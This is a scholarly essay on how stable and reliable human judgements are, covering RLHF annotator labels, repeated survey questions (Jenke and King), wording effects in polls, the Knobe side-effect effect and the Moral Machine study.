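That check assumes that the designers have a judgement to compare the labels with. In Stiennon's summarisation project, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. If the InstructGPT researchers were similar, a contractor who matched them 75% of the time agreed with them about as often as they agreed among themselves, and the "right" label for roughly a quarter of pairs depended on which researcher was asked. The researchers' labels are also answers to a question, so, like the contractors', they can depend on wording, order, or what the researcher had in mind at the time. Extension therefore makes the annotator's private preferences irrelevant, but the same doubts apply to the designers' preferences.

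Designers may also want their system to respect other people's views, in which case annotators who extend the designers' judgement must also provide evidence about those views. Coyne allows for this, but treats it as a minor inconsistency that OpenAI asked prospective contractors which groups' sensitive topics they felt able to recognise. That seems too harsh, because Ouyang and colleagues said they wanted labellers who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. To extend the designers' judgement faithfully, an annotator would have needed to know what those groups minded.

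The content-moderation half of D'Alonzo and colleagues' account is close to extension. A moderator who removes a post under a policy she dislikes is in the same position as the annotator with the padlock. They differ from Coyne mainly over what the company owes everyone else. Coyne thinks a company may impose its own taste in style, because the product and the reputation are its own. But he thinks it should look for evidence on drug doses or offensiveness, and give a representative public authority over political controversies. He would collect labels for these three kinds of question separately. D'Alonzo and colleagues object that RLHF embeds value judgements so deeply that outsiders can hardly examine them, and that companies disclose too little. Saying openly that the labels express company policy wouldn't answer that objection, since users would still need to know what the policy was.

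On both accounts, a company acts wrongly if it screens its annotators, tells them what counts as harmful, and then announces that its chatbot reflects human values. Coyne calls this misattribution and warns that it can launder responsibility. If the chatbot refuses to help with the shed, the company can point to the people who judged the refusal less harmful, although they were applying the company's rule. The labels may be a valid record of how well the annotators followed that rule, but as evidence of what people value, they have all the problems of a survey and the further problem that the annotators were told what to answer.

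The size of this problem depends on how often annotators would have given the same label without the instructions. Ouyang and colleagues said in 2022 that the effect of different instructions needed more study, and Coyne was still calling for such research in 2026. A developer could start by asking annotators for two answers on a sample of pairs, one following the instructions and one giving their own opinion. If the answers nearly always matched, the instructions would barely weaken a claim about the annotators' own values, though the developer would still have to show that 40 screened contractors could represent anyone else.

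## Whether people give the same answer when asked again

In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, the political scientists Libby Jenke and Gary King argue that survey answers are unstable because human beings are variable. They consider this a bigger cause than the missing opinions that Converse blamed or the vague questions that Achen blamed.

### Asking twice in one sitting

Jenke and King measure response instability, the share of people who answer an identical question differently the second time. To interpret that share, they have to assume that nothing relevant has changed between the two askings, that respondents don't remember the question or their answer, and that people who drop out in between are no more or less stable than people who stay.

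It is hard to repeat a question late enough that people have forgotten their first answer but early enough that their circumstances haven't changed and they all still respond. If a council asks a resident about buses in March and again in September, she will probably have forgotten her first answer, but fares may have risen, and some of her neighbours won't return the second form. If the council asks her twice on the same form, she will remember her first answer.

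Jenke and King avoid this problem by using conjoint questions, in which people choose between two invented options described by a list of features. King gave an example in conference slides from September 2026, also titled *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*. Two women are running for Congress, and a 13-row table describes them. One is a 52-year-old divorced Hispanic Republican who opposes abortion but supports a legal status for undocumented immigrants. The other is a 60-year-old married Asian American Democrat who is pro-choice but opposes that legal status. The respondent picks one, answers similar questions about other pairs, and then sees the original pair again, usually with the columns swapped.

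Only a few minutes pass, so there is little time for anything to change or for anyone to leave. People also don't seem to recognise the repeat. In an earlier study by King, Katherine Clayton and others, none of 9,472 respondents mentioned it, even when the researchers asked them to explain their choices. Jenke and King asked 106 people directly (*Supplementary Appendix*, 2026), and those who said they remembered the pair were no better than the rest at recalling which candidate they had picked. If a few people did recognise the repeat and gave the same answer to look consistent, the true instability is higher than the measured figure.

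### About a quarter of people switch

Jenke and King found that, on average across 53 surveys, 23.0% of people gave a different answer when asked the same question again, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had answered at random. Clayton, King and colleagues got the same result when they reran eight published conjoint studies, on subjects ranging from housing developments to climate agreements. They repeated the opening question after four others, and between 73.0% and 80.7% of people chose the same option again, an average of 77%.

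Jenke and King also say that instability has hardly changed in 75 years. Their early evidence is a 1948 study in Elmira, New York, which asked people about their vote twice, a month apart. They estimate that between 11% and 33% changed their answer, a range that allows for any answers from the people who missed the second interview. The midpoint of 22% is very close to 23.0%, but the true figure could be anywhere in that range. Reporting a vote in a real election is also a different task from choosing between two strangers described in a table.

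A survey can give steady overall results even if a quarter of its respondents change their answers when asked again. The eight rerun studies produced 170 estimates of how much a feature, such as a candidate's party, affected people's choices. In the median study, the new estimates correlated at 0.9 with the published ones.

### Better wording, primes and easier choices

If Achen was right, clearer questions should produce steadier answers. Jenke and King tested four questions that the American National Election Studies had rewritten in 2008. The old question on defence spending, for example, described a seven-point scale in a long paragraph. The new one asked whether the government should spend more, less or about the same, and then how much more or less. Instability rose slightly for two of the rewritten questions and fell by slightly more for the other two, but no difference was statistically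 significant.

These experiments were too small to show much. Each had 106 to 120 people, split between the old and new wordings, so the margin of error on each difference was roughly 17 percentage points. A new wording could have cut instability from 30% to 20% without the experiment detecting it.

They also argue that most improvements in wording remove bias, which affects both answers equally. The word "baby" in a question about abortion may make people sound more opposed to it, but it should do so each time they answer. This is a good point about bias, but Achen's complaint was about vagueness, which clearer wording should reduce.

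Jenke and King tested Zaller and Feldman's idea that answers depend on which considerations come to mind. They showed people the same prompt each time they asked a question, which should have brought similar thoughts to mind and made the answers match more often. In the largest test, with 1,037 people, one group read quotations from a Democrat and a Republican about the importance of young leaders. Other groups read about personal qualities, diversity or women in politics. None of the prompts significantly changed how often people gave different answers.

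But the prompts don't seem to have had the same effect both times. According to Jenke and King, the prompt about young leaders shifted people's choices by 11 percentage points the first time and by almost nothing the second. The prompt about women had most of its effect the second time. If the prompts didn't keep people's thoughts the same both times, the experiment is a weak test of whether the same thoughts produce the same answers.

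People may switch partly because the candidates are too similar to choose between. In a survey of 506 people, answers were less stable when the candidates were similar, but about 20% of people still switched when the candidates differed on all six features listed: party, race, gender, age, education and personal qualities. Jenke and King conclude that indifference explains only part of the instability. However, candidates who differ on every feature can still be hard to choose between. A voter might want one candidate's party and the other's honesty, and more differences could make her choice harder.

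A better test would make one candidate clearly preferable to each voter. Clayton, King and colleagues came close in a survey of 431 people. The candidates were all between 54 and 60 and had all gone to famous universities, so party was likely to matter most. About 12% of people changed their answer when asked again, roughly half the usual rate, even though some pairs of candidates belonged to the same party.

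People also change their answers more often when they are rushed. When Jenke and King randomly assigned time limits, about 50% of people gave a different answer when asked again if they had two seconds per question, and 26% did if they had six. Among people who set their own pace, the switching rate levelled off at about 22% after ten seconds. So rushing can make answers nearly random, but taking more time doesn't make them fully stable.

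### What Jenke and King mean by intrinsic stochasticity

Jenke and King attribute much of the remaining instability to what they call intrinsic human stochasticity, or randomness in the person rather than the questionnaire. They compare it to scanning a patient twice in a row, where even a perfect scanner would produce two different images because the patient's heart beats and lungs move.

The researchers tried to separate variation in the person from variation in the instrument by tracking respondents' eyes through a webcam. Respondents' eyes followed different paths over the table on the two occasions, but some of that difference could be tracking error. To measure the error, the researchers filmed one respondent and played the same film to the tracker twice, so that any difference between the two paths had to come from the equipment. By their measure of distance, the film's two paths were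 258 apart, compared with an average of 653 for respondents tracked on two occasions, so they attribute at least 60% of the difference to the people. Respondents whose paths differed more were also more likely to switch candidates, although this doesn't show that looking in a different place caused the switch.

For a question with two options, a simple formula links this randomness to instability. It generalises the calculation for the resident with mixed views on buses. If a person chooses A with probability p each time, and her second choice doesn't depend on her first, her chance of switching is

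2p(1 − p)

That gives 50% if p is 0.5, 18% if p is 0.9, and zero if she always chooses the same option.

The formula doesn't specify where the randomness comes from. A person might have a firm preference and sometimes click the wrong button, or might think of different reasons on different occasions. Jenke and King accept that Zaller and Feldman's account could explain some of the intrinsic stochasticity, and they say that lasting preferences and judgements formed on the spot would look the same in the data. So their "neither" counts against blaming the questionnaire or a complete lack of preferences, but it leaves open whether people had a preference before they were asked.

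### Two groups with the same instability

An instability of 23% could come from two very different groups of people:

- **Everyone wavers a little.** Each person has a favourite and chooses it 87% of the time. The chance of switching is 2 × 0.87 × 0.13, or about 23%.
- **Some people flip coins.** 46% of people choose at random and the other 54% never waver. Half of the coin-flippers switch, which is also 23%.

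Clayton, King and colleagues interpret instability in the first way. They assume that everyone prefers one of the two candidates throughout the survey but sometimes reports the opposite by mistake. At 23% instability, about 13% of answers would be such mistakes. The second group is closer to what Converse described.

If each group's preferences are split evenly between A and B, asking twice cannot distinguish the groups. In both groups, 38.5% of people choose A twice, 38.5% choose B twice, and the rest switch.

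Asking a third time doesn't help. If a person's three answers aren't all the same, one of them is the odd one out, and it differs from each of the other two. So exactly two of the three possible pairs of answers disagree. Once researchers know that 23% of pairs disagree, they can work out that 1.5 × 23%, or 34.5%, of people will give a mixed set of three answers, whatever the reason. The remaining 65.5% will give the same answer three times in both groups. (If preferences were lopsided, three askings could separate the groups, because the balance between A and B within the mixed answers would differ.)

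A fourth asking does separate them:

| Answers to four askings | Everyone wavers a little | Some people flip coins |
|---|---|---|
| All four the same | 57% | 60% |
| Three one way and one the other | 35% | 23% |
| Two each way | 8% | 17% |

A researcher would need about 2,000 people to reliably detect the difference between 57% and 60%. The last row is much more useful. Someone who chooses her favourite 87% of the time will rarely split her answers evenly, whereas someone flipping a coin will do so three times in eight. About a hundred people would usually be enough to tell 8% from 17%.

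Real populations are unlikely to match either group exactly. Jenke and King found that 21% of people who weren't preoccupied at the start of the survey switched answers, compared with about 34% of those who were very preoccupied with things like money or their health. Instability was also 11 percentage points lower in the oldest age group than in the youngest. So people aren't all equally steady, but we can't tell from these averages whether the preoccupied include more coin-flippers or are all slightly less steady.

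Asking the same question four times would show how unevenly instability is spread, but, like Converse's test, it couldn't distinguish someone with no opinion from someone with evenly mixed feelings.

Jenke and King reject the idea that people lack preferences, mainly because survey findings replicate so well and attempts to persuade people usually fail. In his slides, King wrote that nearly all the evidence contradicts Converse. But replication is weak evidence that people have preferences. If 46% of people answered by flipping a coin, the other 54% would still produce much the same pattern in every survey, and the random answers would only make the effects look smaller.

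### Preference or arithmetic

Jenke and King also tried to remove uncertainty about which option was better by telling people the odds. In one survey, 215 people chose between Candidate A and Candidate B for each of four offices. Each time, A had a three in four chance of being better for the voter and the country. Respondents knew nothing else about the candidates, so their best strategy was to choose A every time, but 45% did not. Across eight studies of this general kind, an average of 50.5% of people chose inconsistently.

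Many seem to have been probability matching, which means choosing each option about as often as it is likely to be right. Psychologists have observed this in people and in animals such as pigeons and fish. It is less accurate than always choosing the option more likely to be right. If A is right three times in four, someone who always chooses A will be right 75% of the time, while someone who chooses A at random three-quarters of the time will be right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625).

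This is good evidence that people can know which option is more likely to be better and still not choose it every time. It is less clear that they were choosing randomly. A person might reason that if A has a three in four chance of being better for each office, A is probably better for three of the four offices, and vote A, A, A, B. This is a mistake about probability, but she might make the same mistake tomorrow, so her votes could differ between offices and still be the same when she is asked again.

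In two of the studies, the researchers first checked that people understood the odds and corrected those who didn't. This makes simple misreading less likely but doesn't rule out bad arithmetic, because someone can correctly report that B has a one in four chance and still think B deserves one vote in four.

Another study asked people to divide ten votes between two candidates and treated splitting them as a sign of randomness. But someone who splits them seven to three may be expressing a mild preference precisely, and might give the same split every time.

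Two studies did repeat a single question, so they come closer to the ordinary measure of instability. According to Jenke and King, one of these gave the better candidate a nine in ten chance. Someone who chose each candidate in proportion to those odds, known as probability matching, would be inconsistent only 18% of the time. Yet in each of the eight studies, including this one, at least 45% of people chose inconsistently, so probability matching cannot fully explain the result. The researchers had swapped the candidates' odds when they asked again, and anyone who missed the swap and chose A again would have looked inconsistent.

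In a survey of 269 people, some voted four times on the basis of the odds, and others voted four times between the same two candidates described in an ordinary conjoint table. Those given the odds were less consistent. Jenke and King take this as indirect evidence for randomness in decision-making. It also suggests that telling people the odds gives them a reason to spread their votes that they don't have when choosing between described candidates. If so, the 50.5% is a poor measure of how much people waver over their actual preferences.

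### From invented candidates to real opinions

Nobody had an opinion about the 52-year-old Republican before seeing her in the table. She also shares views with both parties, so most voters will find something to like and something to dislike. By contrast, a resident who has wanted later buses for years already has a settled opinion before being asked.

Clayton, King and colleagues asked people which party they preferred and what they thought about the size of government and affirmative action, and also had them choose between candidates who differed on those subjects. About a week later they asked everything again. Between 86.7% and 97.4% of people gave the same answer to the ordinary questions, while 79.5% chose the same candidate. Some people may have remembered their answers to the simpler questions, which would make their opinions look steadier than they were.

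Other ordinary questions were much less stable. Jenke and King repeated ten of them within one survey of 3,521 people, with conjoint questions in between. Almost nobody changed their answer about their gender, but 53% changed their answer to a long question asking them to place themselves on a seven-point scale between tougher environmental regulation and less burden on business. The figure for questions about the invented candidates was 26%.

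Jenke and King conclude that harder questions produce more instability, and recommend simpler ones. But some of the difference in instability comes from the number of options. A person who moves from 5 to 6 on the environmental scale counts as having changed her answer, although her position has hardly changed. If everyone had picked one of the seven numbers at random each time, 86% would have changed their answers, so the 53% who did isn't "worse than a coin flip".

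The researchers also had Claude, Anthropic's language model, answer the survey as 1,500 simulated people with the same mix of backgrounds as the real respondents. The simulated people changed their answers much less often, which Jenke and King used as evidence that bots hadn't filled in many of their surveys. The result also shows that a simulation can match a population's age, income and politics but underestimate how often its members change their answers.

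The 23% figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of how often people switch on difficult choices between unfamiliar options, but a poor one for opinions in general. Comparing two new poems is more like the candidate task than like reporting one's party, though only repeated labels can show whether annotators switch as often.

### Whose opinions stay the same

Jenke and King cite Freeder and colleagues for finding a personal characteristic that affects instability. Freeder and colleagues' own conclusion is much closer to Converse's, because they found in more than one panel that people who knew where the candidates stood gave more stable answers. Across six American and British panels, the average correlation between answers in different interviews was 0.82 for people who placed the parties or candidates correctly on all four economic questions, and 0.34 for people who got none right.

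Freeder and colleagues compared each person's answers on different issues to rule out the possibility that the knowledgeable people were just paying more attention to the survey or were less preoccupied. The same person was about 12 percentage points more likely to stay on the same side of an issue if she knew where the parties stood on it. A general tendency to waver can't explain that, because it would affect her answers on every issue. Jenke and King could reply that some questions are harder than others, and that people both waver more and know less about the parties when a question is hard.

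On most issues, even people who knew their party's position gave unstable answers if they disagreed with it. This casts some doubt on the idea that expertise or careful reading produces stability, since these people had presumably read the question as carefully as those who agreed with their party. Exceptions included abortion and marijuana legalisation, on which people held steady views even when they disagreed with their party.

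These interviews were months or years apart, so some people may have changed their minds for good reasons. Freeder and colleagues also had only two answers from most people, which makes it hard to tell those who answer at random from those who waver a little. But they cite two 2001 studies by Jennifer Hill and Hanspeter Kriesi, based on panels with four interviews, as fitting Converse's and Zaller's accounts better than the measurement-error explanation.

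Even the stable answers may not be independent judgements. Freeder and colleagues couldn't tell how many people had chosen a party because they agreed with its policies and how many had adopted the policies because they liked the party. They suspect that adopting the party's policies is common. A voter who repeats her party's line at every interview looks as consistent as one who formed her own view and chose her party to match.

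## Whether survey and philosophical findings survive a change of wording or answer format

Jenke and King repeated the same question, but a finding can pass that test and still depend on the question's wording or the answers offered. To check for this, researchers usually assign respondents at random to different versions of the question and compare the totals. Because the assignment is random, the groups should hold similar opinions, so any large difference between the totals must come from the versions.

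### Agreeing with a statement and with its opposite

Some people tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, which survey researchers call acquiescence. They may want to be polite or find agreeing quicker than thinking of an objection.

In the 1970s, Schuman and Presser asked some Americans whether they agreed that "Individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness". They asked others whether they agreed with the reverse, that social conditions were more to blame. A third group was asked to choose between the two causes.

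| What respondents saw | Blamed individuals | Blamed social conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Statement blaming individuals | 60% (agreed) | 40% (disagreed) |
| Choice between the two | 46% | 54% |
| Statement blaming social conditions | 43% (disagreed) | 57% (agreed) |

A newspaper could have reported that most Americans blamed individuals or that most blamed social conditions, depending on which agreement figure it used. The two figures add up to 117%, so if the groups were alike, at least 17% of people would have agreed with both statements.

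If exactly 17% would have agreed with whichever statement they were given, and everyone else answered consistently, then 43% consistently blamed individuals and 40% social conditions. When people had to choose, 46% blamed individuals, 3 points more than the consistent group. So the 17% split into about 3 points who chose individuals and 14 who chose social conditions. Sampling error makes that split very rough, but it suggests that people who agree with everything may still have an opinion that a direct choice can reveal.

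A common remedy is to reverse half the statements in a questionnaire, so that people's habit of agreeing doesn't push the total towards one side. Here that would give the average of 60% and 43%, or about 52% blaming individuals. That is still about six points above the 46% who blamed individuals when they could see both options.

The other remedy is to name the options. A researcher can ask people how good their health is and list answers from "very bad" to "very good", instead of asking whether they agree that "my health is good". Willem Saris, Melanie Revilla, Jon Krosnick and Eric Shaeffer (2010) compared the two kinds of question in experiments within the European Social Survey and found that the agree/disagree versions gave much poorer measurements. Agree/disagree questions require an extra step, because a respondent has to form a view of her health and then work out how closely it matches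 the statement. The answer can also be ambiguous, since someone who disagrees that her health is "fair" may be very ill or very well.

The Finnish study of policy proposals found little sign of a habit of agreeing, but its respondents rated proposals from good to bad, so they had no statements to agree with.

### Forbidding and not allowing

In 1941 the pollster Donald Rugg published an experiment on free speech. Some Americans answered the question "Do you think the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy?" Others answered the same question with "allow" in place of "forbid".

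| Question | Against the speeches | For permitting them | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the country forbid them? | 46% (yes) | 39% (no) | 15% |
| Should the country allow them? | 62% (no) | 21% (yes) | 17% |

Forbidding something and not allowing it mean the same thing, yet 62% said no to allowing the speeches and only 46% said yes to forbidding them, a gap of 16 points. Acquiescence, the habit of saying yes, can't explain the gap, because it would raise the 46% and lower the 62%. In 1986, Schwarz and the psychologist Hans-Jürgen Hippler proposed that forbidding and allowing both sound like something the government actively does, so people with weak views say no to either. On that account, 46% of Rugg's respondents firmly wanted a ban, 21% firmly wanted the speeches permitted, and another 16% to 18% would have said no to both questions.

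In 1999 the Dutch linguist Bregje Holleman pooled many experiments comparing "forbid" and "allow" questions. She concluded that the two wordings measure the same attitude but put the line between yes and no in different places. Answering yes to either question expresses a strong view, and answering no expresses a mild one. Changing the wording is like changing the pass mark of an exam, which alters how many candidates pass but not their ranking.

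If that is right, comparisons should hold under either wording even though the percentages differ. When Schuman and Presser repeated Rugg's questions in the 1970s, they found Americans far more tolerant of the speeches than in 1940 on either wording, though a large gap between the wordings remained. A historian could therefore say that tolerance had grown, but to say what share of the public was tolerant in 1940, she would have to specify the question.

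### The chairman who doesn't care

The best-known finding in experimental philosophy also comes from comparing two versions of a story. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked 78 people in a Manhattan park to read one of them. In the first, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman says that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much money as he can. The programme goes ahead and the environment suffers. The second version replaces "harm" with "help" throughout, and the environment benefits.

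Of those who read about harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read about help said he had helped it intentionally. Knobe got a similar result, 77% and 30%, with a lieutenant who sends a squad to a hilltop knowing that the move will bring soldiers into the line of fire or take them out of it.

The chairman knows the same amount and cares equally little about the side effect in both stories. Knobe concluded that people's moral judgement of a side effect influences whether they call it intentional, which would be odd if "intentionally" only described a state of mind. Philosophers call this influence the side-effect effect, or the Knobe effect.

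If Adams and Steadman are right that people call the harm intentional to avoid excusing the chairman, people should stop calling it intentional when they have a better way to express blame. Steve Guglielmo and Bertram Malle tested this in 2010 by asking people which of several descriptions of the chairman's action was most accurate. The options included that he had harmed the environment "knowingly" and that he had harmed it "intentionally". Most people chose "knowingly", and hardly anyone chose "intentionally".

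But someone who picks the most accurate description may still accept the others. A person who has to choose between "poodle" and "dog" will probably say "poodle" and still think the animal is a dog. The answers may therefore not reflect what people think. In *Can the Knobe Effect Be Explained Away?*, Cova, Lantian and Boudesseul (2016) examined this objection and another, that non-moral factors such as what the chairman wanted explain the whole effect. They found that the usual question didn't exaggerate how many people considered the harm intentional, and that moral judgements still made a difference after they controlled for the other factors.

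The effect also appears when people rate their agreement on a scale instead of answering yes or no. Many Labs 2, a large replication project published in 2018, gave the chairman stories to about 8,000 people in many countries. On a seven-point scale, average agreement that the chairman had acted intentionally was about 5.3 in the harm story and 2.2 in the help story. The effect size, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of answers, was about 1.75. Many findings in psychology have effect sizes below 0.5.

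### A sentence that seemed to cancel the effect

Matthew Lindauer and Nicholas Southwood suspected that earlier experiments hadn't let people blame the chairman strongly enough. In 2021 they had people read the harm story and rate a sentence stating that the chairman had not harmed the environment intentionally, but had done so knowingly, was morally responsible and deserved blame. People tended to agree, about as readily as those who had read the help story agreed that the chairman hadn't helped intentionally. Lindauer and Southwood concluded that the effect disappears once people can condemn him in another way.

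That conclusion assumes that people agreed with both halves of the sentence, but they might have accepted the first half only to express the second. In 2022, Justin Sytsma and two colleagues tested this by having 67 people rank four sentences, one for each combination of intentional or not and blameworthy or not. Participants could blame the chairman without calling the harm intentional, yet 52% ranked "intentional and blameworthy" first, and only 21% ranked "not intentional, but blameworthy" first.

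In another experiment, 54 people rated whether the chairman was to blame before they rated whether he had acted intentionally. After blaming him, most still agreed that he had acted intentionally, and no one said that he was to blame but had not acted intentionally.

In the remaining experiment, Sytsma's team asked 50 people to rate all four sentences on a seven-point agreement scale. Eighty percent agreed that the harm was intentional and blameworthy, but half of the 50 agreed with both that sentence and the one describing the harm as *not* intentional, but blameworthy.

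Acquiescence can't explain much of this, because people who agree with everything would also have accepted the other sentences. Only 18% agreed both that the chairman acted intentionally and was to blame and that he acted intentionally and was not to blame. Only 10% agreed with both the first of these sentences and the one saying that he neither acted intentionally nor was to blame. Acquiescence doesn't affect the ranking experiment, because participants can't put every sentence first.

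Sytsma and his colleagues think the word "but" may change what "intentionally" means. In "not intentionally, but knowingly", the contrast suggests a narrow sense, in which people do something intentionally only if they want to do it or choose it as a means to something else. Without the contrast, someone who knows about the harm and is to blame for it may count as causing it intentionally. This fits earlier work by Shaun Nichols and Joseph Ulatowski, who asked people to explain their answers about the chairman. Those who denied that he acted intentionally tended to mention his motives, while those who said he did tended to mention what he knew.

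The difference between harm and help has therefore survived yes/no questions and agreement scales, and the verdict on harm has survived ranking and separate ratings of blame. The experiments by Sytsma's team were small and used only the harm story, so they don't show how large the difference is when people can express blame separately. The 82% no longer has a simple interpretation. If "intentionally" has a wide and a narrow sense, the share of people who say the chairman acted intentionally depends on which sense the question suggests, and neither answer need be a mistake.

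### Knobe against Stich and Machery

Knobe has since argued for a much broader kind of stability. In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Robust Across Demographic Differences* (2019), he held that people of different cultures and ages have surprisingly similar intuitions. He cited 30 studies with 12,696 participants.

Stich and Machery (2021), in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, accused Knobe of cherry-picking. They listed 100 studies that reported demographic differences, with over 40 million participants in total, and noted that he had cited only four of the papers those studies came from. Ten of the 100 studies concerned the side-effect effect, which Knobe himself discovered, and he had mentioned none of them.

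These totals make the evidence look stronger than it is. The Moral Machine, an online experiment about driverless cars, accounts for 39.6 million of the 40 million, but that figure is the number of decisions, many of them made by the same people. Stich and Machery themselves called the total rather misleading, and put it at just over 93,000 without the three largest studies. They also counted personality and thinking style as demographic features. Only two of the ten studies on the side-effect effect compared cultures.

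Most importantly, their list gives no effect sizes, because the original papers don't always calculate them. A large enough study can detect a difference of one or two percentage points, so a hundred studies could report differences whether intuitions vary a great deal or hardly at all.

Suppose John has heard only that Gödel proved a famous theorem, but a man called Schmidt actually proved it and Gödel stole the credit. When John says "Gödel", does he mean the man who proved the theorem or the man who stole it? In 2004 Machery, Stich and others reported that Western and East Asian students tended to answer differently. Knobe (2021), in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, combined the data from later studies of this and similar stories. The man who stole the theorem, or his equivalent in the other stories, was chosen in 56% of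 Western answers and 45% of Asian answers. Stich and Machery can fairly count that as a cultural difference, though Knobe is more struck by how evenly both groups are divided.

The gap was also smaller or absent in some versions of the story, and reversed in others. A change of task may matter even more. Knobe cites Michael Devitt and Nicolas Porot, who had people use the name instead of judging what John meant by it. The way people used it clearly fitted the view that the name belongs to the thief. Anyone who claims that cultures differ about how names work, or that people everywhere are torn, has to explain why using a name and answering a question about it give different results.

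Cullen had warned that the same wording might affect two groups differently, and the side-effect effect is an example. Erin Robbins and colleagues tested it in several societies in 2017. In some, people showed the reverse of the American pattern and were more likely to call the help intentional. But their story was about a High Chief instead of a company boss. People in Samoa and Vanuatu were far less inclined to call the help intentional when the same story was about a commoner. In *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, a reply to an earlier draft of the criticism, Knobe argues that the societies differ in their deference to chiefs and not in what they mean by "intentionally". Robbins and colleagues interpret their results similarly. So the study belongs on Stich and Machery's list, but it is weak evidence that the concept varies.

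In the same reply, Knobe conceded their point that intuitions vary with personality and thinking style. For instance, 42% of the people who did worst on a test of reflective thinking said that nobody could have free will in a universe where earlier events determine everything, compared with 63% of those who did best. He also accepted their point that philosophers often differ from everybody else. Stich and Machery had cited Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman, who found large differences between philosophers and other academics when they judged whether someone in a story knew something.

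### Changing the room and changing the question

Knobe's 2021 paper also argued that people's intuitions are stable across the circumstances in which they answer. His main evidence is a series of failed replications. In one study, people who washed their hands after a disgusting film clip made milder moral judgements than people who didn't, with an effect size of 0.85. A repeat found an effect size of 0.01. In another experiment, 57 people drank something sweet, neutral or bitter, and the bitter drink seemed to make their moral judgements much harsher, with an effect size of 1.22. A repeat with 1,137 people found almost no effect. An analysis of 51 studies of disgust found an average effect size of 0.11, which fell to roughly zero after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

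The evidence on whether reflection changes people's answers is less decisive. An early study found that people were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several if they had just worked through tricky puzzles. A repeat with 729 people found a statistically insignificant effect of 0.14. It is hard to distinguish an effect that small from zero with a sample of that size, but the result does make a large effect unlikely. Order effects have also failed to replicate in the Truetemp case, but they replicate reliably in one kind of moral dilemma. People who have just considered pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley are less willing to divert a trolley towards one person to save five.

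All of these experiments changed the circumstances and kept the question the same. Knobe explicitly limits his claim to such cases. He calls people's intuitions inconsistent, not unstable, when different questions get answers that can't all be true. In one of his own studies, with Nichols, people read about a universe in which everything that happens is completely caused by what happened before. Most said no when asked whether anyone there could be fully morally responsible, but when asked about Bill, who lives there and has killed his wife and children, most said he was fully responsible.

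Both judgements may be stable by Knobe's definition. But a researcher who had asked only one of the questions would have reported either that most people think responsibility is possible in such a universe or that most think it isn't, depending on which question it was.

Knobe's evidence even makes the wording look more important. He reports that when researchers repeated a set of philosophical experiments that changed the text people read, 90% succeeded, but almost none of those that changed the surroundings did. Changing a sentence often has a large and repeatable effect on people's answers, while a change in surroundings such as a bad smell in the room makes little difference.

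Stich and Machery are right that Knobe's original selection left out many reported differences. Knobe has the better evidence on the size of the differences he examined, since those between cultures were often small compared with the disagreement within each culture. Neither side has shown how intuitions in general vary, because researchers choose which cases to test. Stich and Machery add that, as far as they knew, nobody had tried to replicate the cross-cultural studies Knobe relied on in 2019.

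### Whom a driverless car should spare

The Moral Machine, which supplied most of Stich and Machery's 40 million, is a forced-choice study. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2018) built a website that showed visitors a driverless car whose brakes had failed. Visitors had to choose whether the car would stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The groups differed in features such as number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and in whether they were crossing legally.

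Visitors from 233 countries and territories made 39.6 million decisions. They mostly preferred to spare people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones, so when the choice was simply between young and old, they spared the young about three-quarters of the time.

The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020) pointed out that visitors could not say the car should ignore such things. Their own surveys added an option for the car to treat both groups equally. Most people chose it when the groups differed in personal features such as age, sex or status. Bigman and Gray concluded that people want driverless cars to treat human lives equally, and that the forced choice had hidden this.

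Awad and colleagues published a reply in the same journal defending their approach. There is a good case for forcing the choice, because if the brakes have failed and somebody is going to die, "treat them equally" doesn't settle who. Some people may also pick that answer because they can be proud of it and avoid an unpleasant decision. A forced choice also doesn't create a preference where none exists. If visitors had been indifferent to age and chosen at random, the 49-point gap between how often they spared the young and the old would have been close to zero.

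But a forced choice can't show how much people care. Suppose 10 people in 100 want cars to protect the young, and the other 90 want cars to ignore age. If those 90 had to choose, 65 might save the child and 25 the pensioner. The forced choice would then show 75% sparing the young, while the version with an equal-treatment option would show 90% against considering age. Both figures would be accurate, and nobody would have changed their mind.

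The two formats also measure different judgements. Moral Machine respondents judge which of two outcomes is less bad, while Bigman and Gray's option concerns the rule that a car should follow. A person can think it sadder when a child dies and still not want a machine to sort pedestrians by age. It would be better to ask everyone about the rule first, and then ask those who chose equal treatment what the car should do if it had to hit someone. The question about the rule is more relevant to a government writing regulations. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had already answered it in 2017 by rejecting any distinction between victims based on personal features such as age or sex.

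## Whether preference labels survive repetition, rewording and a change of format

Developers rarely ask an annotator to judge the same replies twice, so there is much less direct evidence about preference labels than about survey answers. Gavin Abercrombie and colleagues reviewed research on language data in 2023 and found that few researchers reported how far annotators agreed with their own earlier labels. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues looked for repeated or nearly repeated items in two public datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies on a slider, and in PluriHarms they scored how harmful a request to a chatbot was, so neither dataset consists of ordinary preference labels.

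### Four types of response and four tests

Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses into four types, each with its own remedy:

| Type | What lies behind the response | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonattitude | No preference; the annotator answers because the task requires it | Drop it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement made on the spot from whatever stood out | Ask more carefully |
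| Measurement artifact | Confusion about the task or the scale | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real value or taste, perhaps not fully settled | Train on it |

They propose four consistency tests to tell these apart. The temporal test repeats an item later, the framing test rewords it, and the order test swaps the positions of two replies. The cross-item test checks whether someone's answers to different items about the same value are consistent with each other. In their scheme, failing the temporal test suggests a nonattitude, and failing the framing test suggests a constructed preference.

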